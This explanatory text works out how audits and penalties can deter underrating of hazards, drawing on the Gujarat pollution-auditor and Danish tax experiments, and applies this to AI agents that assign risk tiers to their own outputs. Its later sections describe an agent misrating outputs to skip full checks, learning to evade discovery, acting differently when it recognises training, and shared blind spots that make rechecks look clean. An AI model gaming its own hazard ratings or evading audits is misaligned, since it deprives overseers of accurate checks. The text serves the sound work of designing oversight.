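To deter a team from underrating a hazard, the penalty has to exceed s/d, where s is the amount the team saves and d is the chance of being caught. Suppose a product team avoids two weeks of review, worth $5,000 a day, by describing its launch as low-risk. If the company audits 5 percent of such launches and its reviewers recognise 80 percent of the misrated ones, d is 4 percent. The team saves $70,000, so the penalty would have to exceed $1.75 million.

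Few companies would penalise a team that heavily. They can instead audit more launches or make the full check faster. If the check took two days, the saving would fall to $10,000 and a penalty of $250,000 would be enough.

The penalty also has to grow with the number of misratings. If a team misrates 100 outputs and saves $50 on each, a 3 percent audit has a 95 percent chance of catching at least one, so a single penalty of $5,300 would on average outweigh the $5,000 saved. With 1,000 misratings the team saves $50,000, but the expected penalty can't exceed $5,300, so a fixed penalty doesn't deter a team that misrates often enough. Charging for each misrating found solves this, and at a 3 percent audit rate the charge should be more than 33 times the saving on one output.

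Large savings can also outweigh a legal penalty. Boeing reportedly promised Southwest a discount if the MAX required simulator training. On just two airplanes, that discount would have cost Boeing $2 million, twice the 2020 Act's maximum penalty for one violation, so the penalty would be smaller than the savings even if discovery were certain. The crashes cost Boeing far more, but a company that doesn't expect a crash won't include one in the calculation.

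The condition doesn't cover people who believe their low rating is right, because they see no penalty to weigh. Punishing them can teach others to hide doubts or rate everything high. Bodkin and colleagues direct the consequences at the work and the unit instead. A failed audit would not count against anyone in a performance review, but it would pause every release that depends on the work. Repeated failures would suspend the unit's authority to release anything. If the team kept postponing the audit meeting, its work would go on hold until the meeting happened.

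### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Economists tested whether better incentives make auditors more honest in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state's most polluting plants had been required to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. The plants chose the auditors and often paid them less than the measurements cost.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment on 473 plants. A random half of the plants were each assigned an auditor at random, who was paid a flat 45,000 rupees from a common pool instead of the usual 24,000 or so. Engineering colleges then repeated a random 20 percent of these auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The auditors knew the percentage but not which readings would be repeated. In the second year, the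 more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Repeat measurements at plants under the old arrangement showed that 29 percent of auditors' readings falsely reported compliance. Auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but in the repeat measurements 59 percent did. The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from recruiting more honest firms.

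The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, almost entirely because the dirtiest plants cleaned up. The share of readings within the limits barely changed. Duflo and colleagues link this pattern to the regulator's penalties. A plant less than 50 percent over the limit received a closure notice or lost its electricity in under 10 percent of cases, while a plant at more than ten times the limit did so in over 70 percent. This fits the incentive condition, because accurate audits raised the chance of discovery for every plant, but only the plants facing a large penalty had much reason to act.

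The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because the plants received all the changes together. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay had an effect of its own, but that comparison was not randomised. Some false reporting continued, and collusion between auditors and the colleges may take longer than two years to develop. The study's estimates, an extra cost of about $1,300 per plant and a benefit of about $7,300, are by its own account far from definitive.

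### Tax returns in Denmark

In Gujarat, the researchers improved the reports of people who had a reason to distort them. Denmark's tax system shows how much easier checking becomes when someone other than the taxpayer supplies the information. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011), Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues studied more than 40,000 Danish tax filers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the other half. The next year it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

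The audits found almost no evasion on income that a third party, such as an employer, had already reported to the authority, but substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayers reported. Earlier audits and the threatening letters made people declare more of their self-reported income. They had no effect on income reported by third parties, where there was little to correct.

The experiment randomised the audits but not the type of income, so part of the gap may reflect differences between wage earners and others, such as the self-employed. Still, the result supports computing an AI output's tier from records the requester doesn't write, such as the operating system's log of changed files. Random audits can then focus on what the agent or team still reports itself.

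### Penalties for an AI agent

An AI agent can't pay a fine, but a penalty could apply to its developer and user, who also gain from a low rating, or to the agent's training.

#### Loss of low-tier access

After an audit finds a misrating, the gate could send the agent's next K low-tier outputs to the full check. If each check takes as much effort as the misrating saved, the penalty is K times the saving. This suspension deters misrating when K is greater than 1/d, where d is the chance of catching a misrating. At a 3 percent audit rate with a reliable check, any suspension longer than 33 outputs is enough. A suspension of 300 would also bring the highest plausible misrating rate back down to 1 percent if all 300 checks came back clean.

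The suspension makes the product slower, which gives the user and the developer a reason to improve the ratings, but it may not affect the agent at all. An agent that starts each session afresh has no record that a copy of it was caught yesterday, whereas Danish taxpayers could change their next return because they remembered the audit. A developer could mention the audits in the agent's instructions and test whether this helps by comparing misrating rates with and without the notice.

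False findings also add work. If the full check wrongly objects to one harmless output in 200, auditing 300 outputs a day produces 1.5 false findings on average. With a suspension of 300 outputs each time, they add 450 full checks a day, or more than 37 hours of work at five minutes each. A second reviewer should confirm a finding before the suspension starts. The gate also has to attach the suspension to the user's account or project, or the user can escape it by switching to another agent.

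#### Correction in training

A developer can instead use misratings as training examples and lower the agent's reward for them. This changes the agent itself, and so every copy of the model. It works better before release, because the developer can check every output in a training environment. Suppose that misrating an output as low-hazard raises the agent's expected reward by 0.1 points. With every output checked, a penalty slightly above 0.1 is enough. If the developer audits only 3 percent of outputs, the penalty has to exceed 3.3 points, and rare, large penalties make training erratic.

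But the agent may learn to avoid discovery instead of rating honestly. If the full check accepts one misrated output in ten, training rewards the ones it accepts. The agent might also learn to behave differently when it recognises a training environment. The developer therefore needs a separate check, which it never uses for training, to measure whether misratings have become rarer. If training penalises only ratings that are too low, the agent can avoid penalties by rating everything high. A small penalty for each unnecessary high rating would counter that.

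#### Who checks the reviewer

The Gujarat experiment applies most directly to companies that choose their own reviewer. A developer that selects the model that approves its agent's actions, and sets that model's approval threshold, is in much the same position as a plant that hires its own auditor. An outside body could assign the reviewers, pay them from a common fund and recheck a random share of their verdicts, as the researchers did in Gujarat. If the body rechecks 20 percent of verdicts, a reviewer that wrongly clears ten outputs has an 89 percent chance of having at least one of them rechecked.

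AI outputs are harder to recheck than pollution in one respect. The colleges in Gujarat measured the same chimney or drain again, so their readings didn't depend on what the auditor had written. If one model rechecked another and both had the same blind spot, they would agree, and the audit would wrongly look clean. The recheck should therefore use different evidence, such as a trial run or an expert's investigation of what the output changed.
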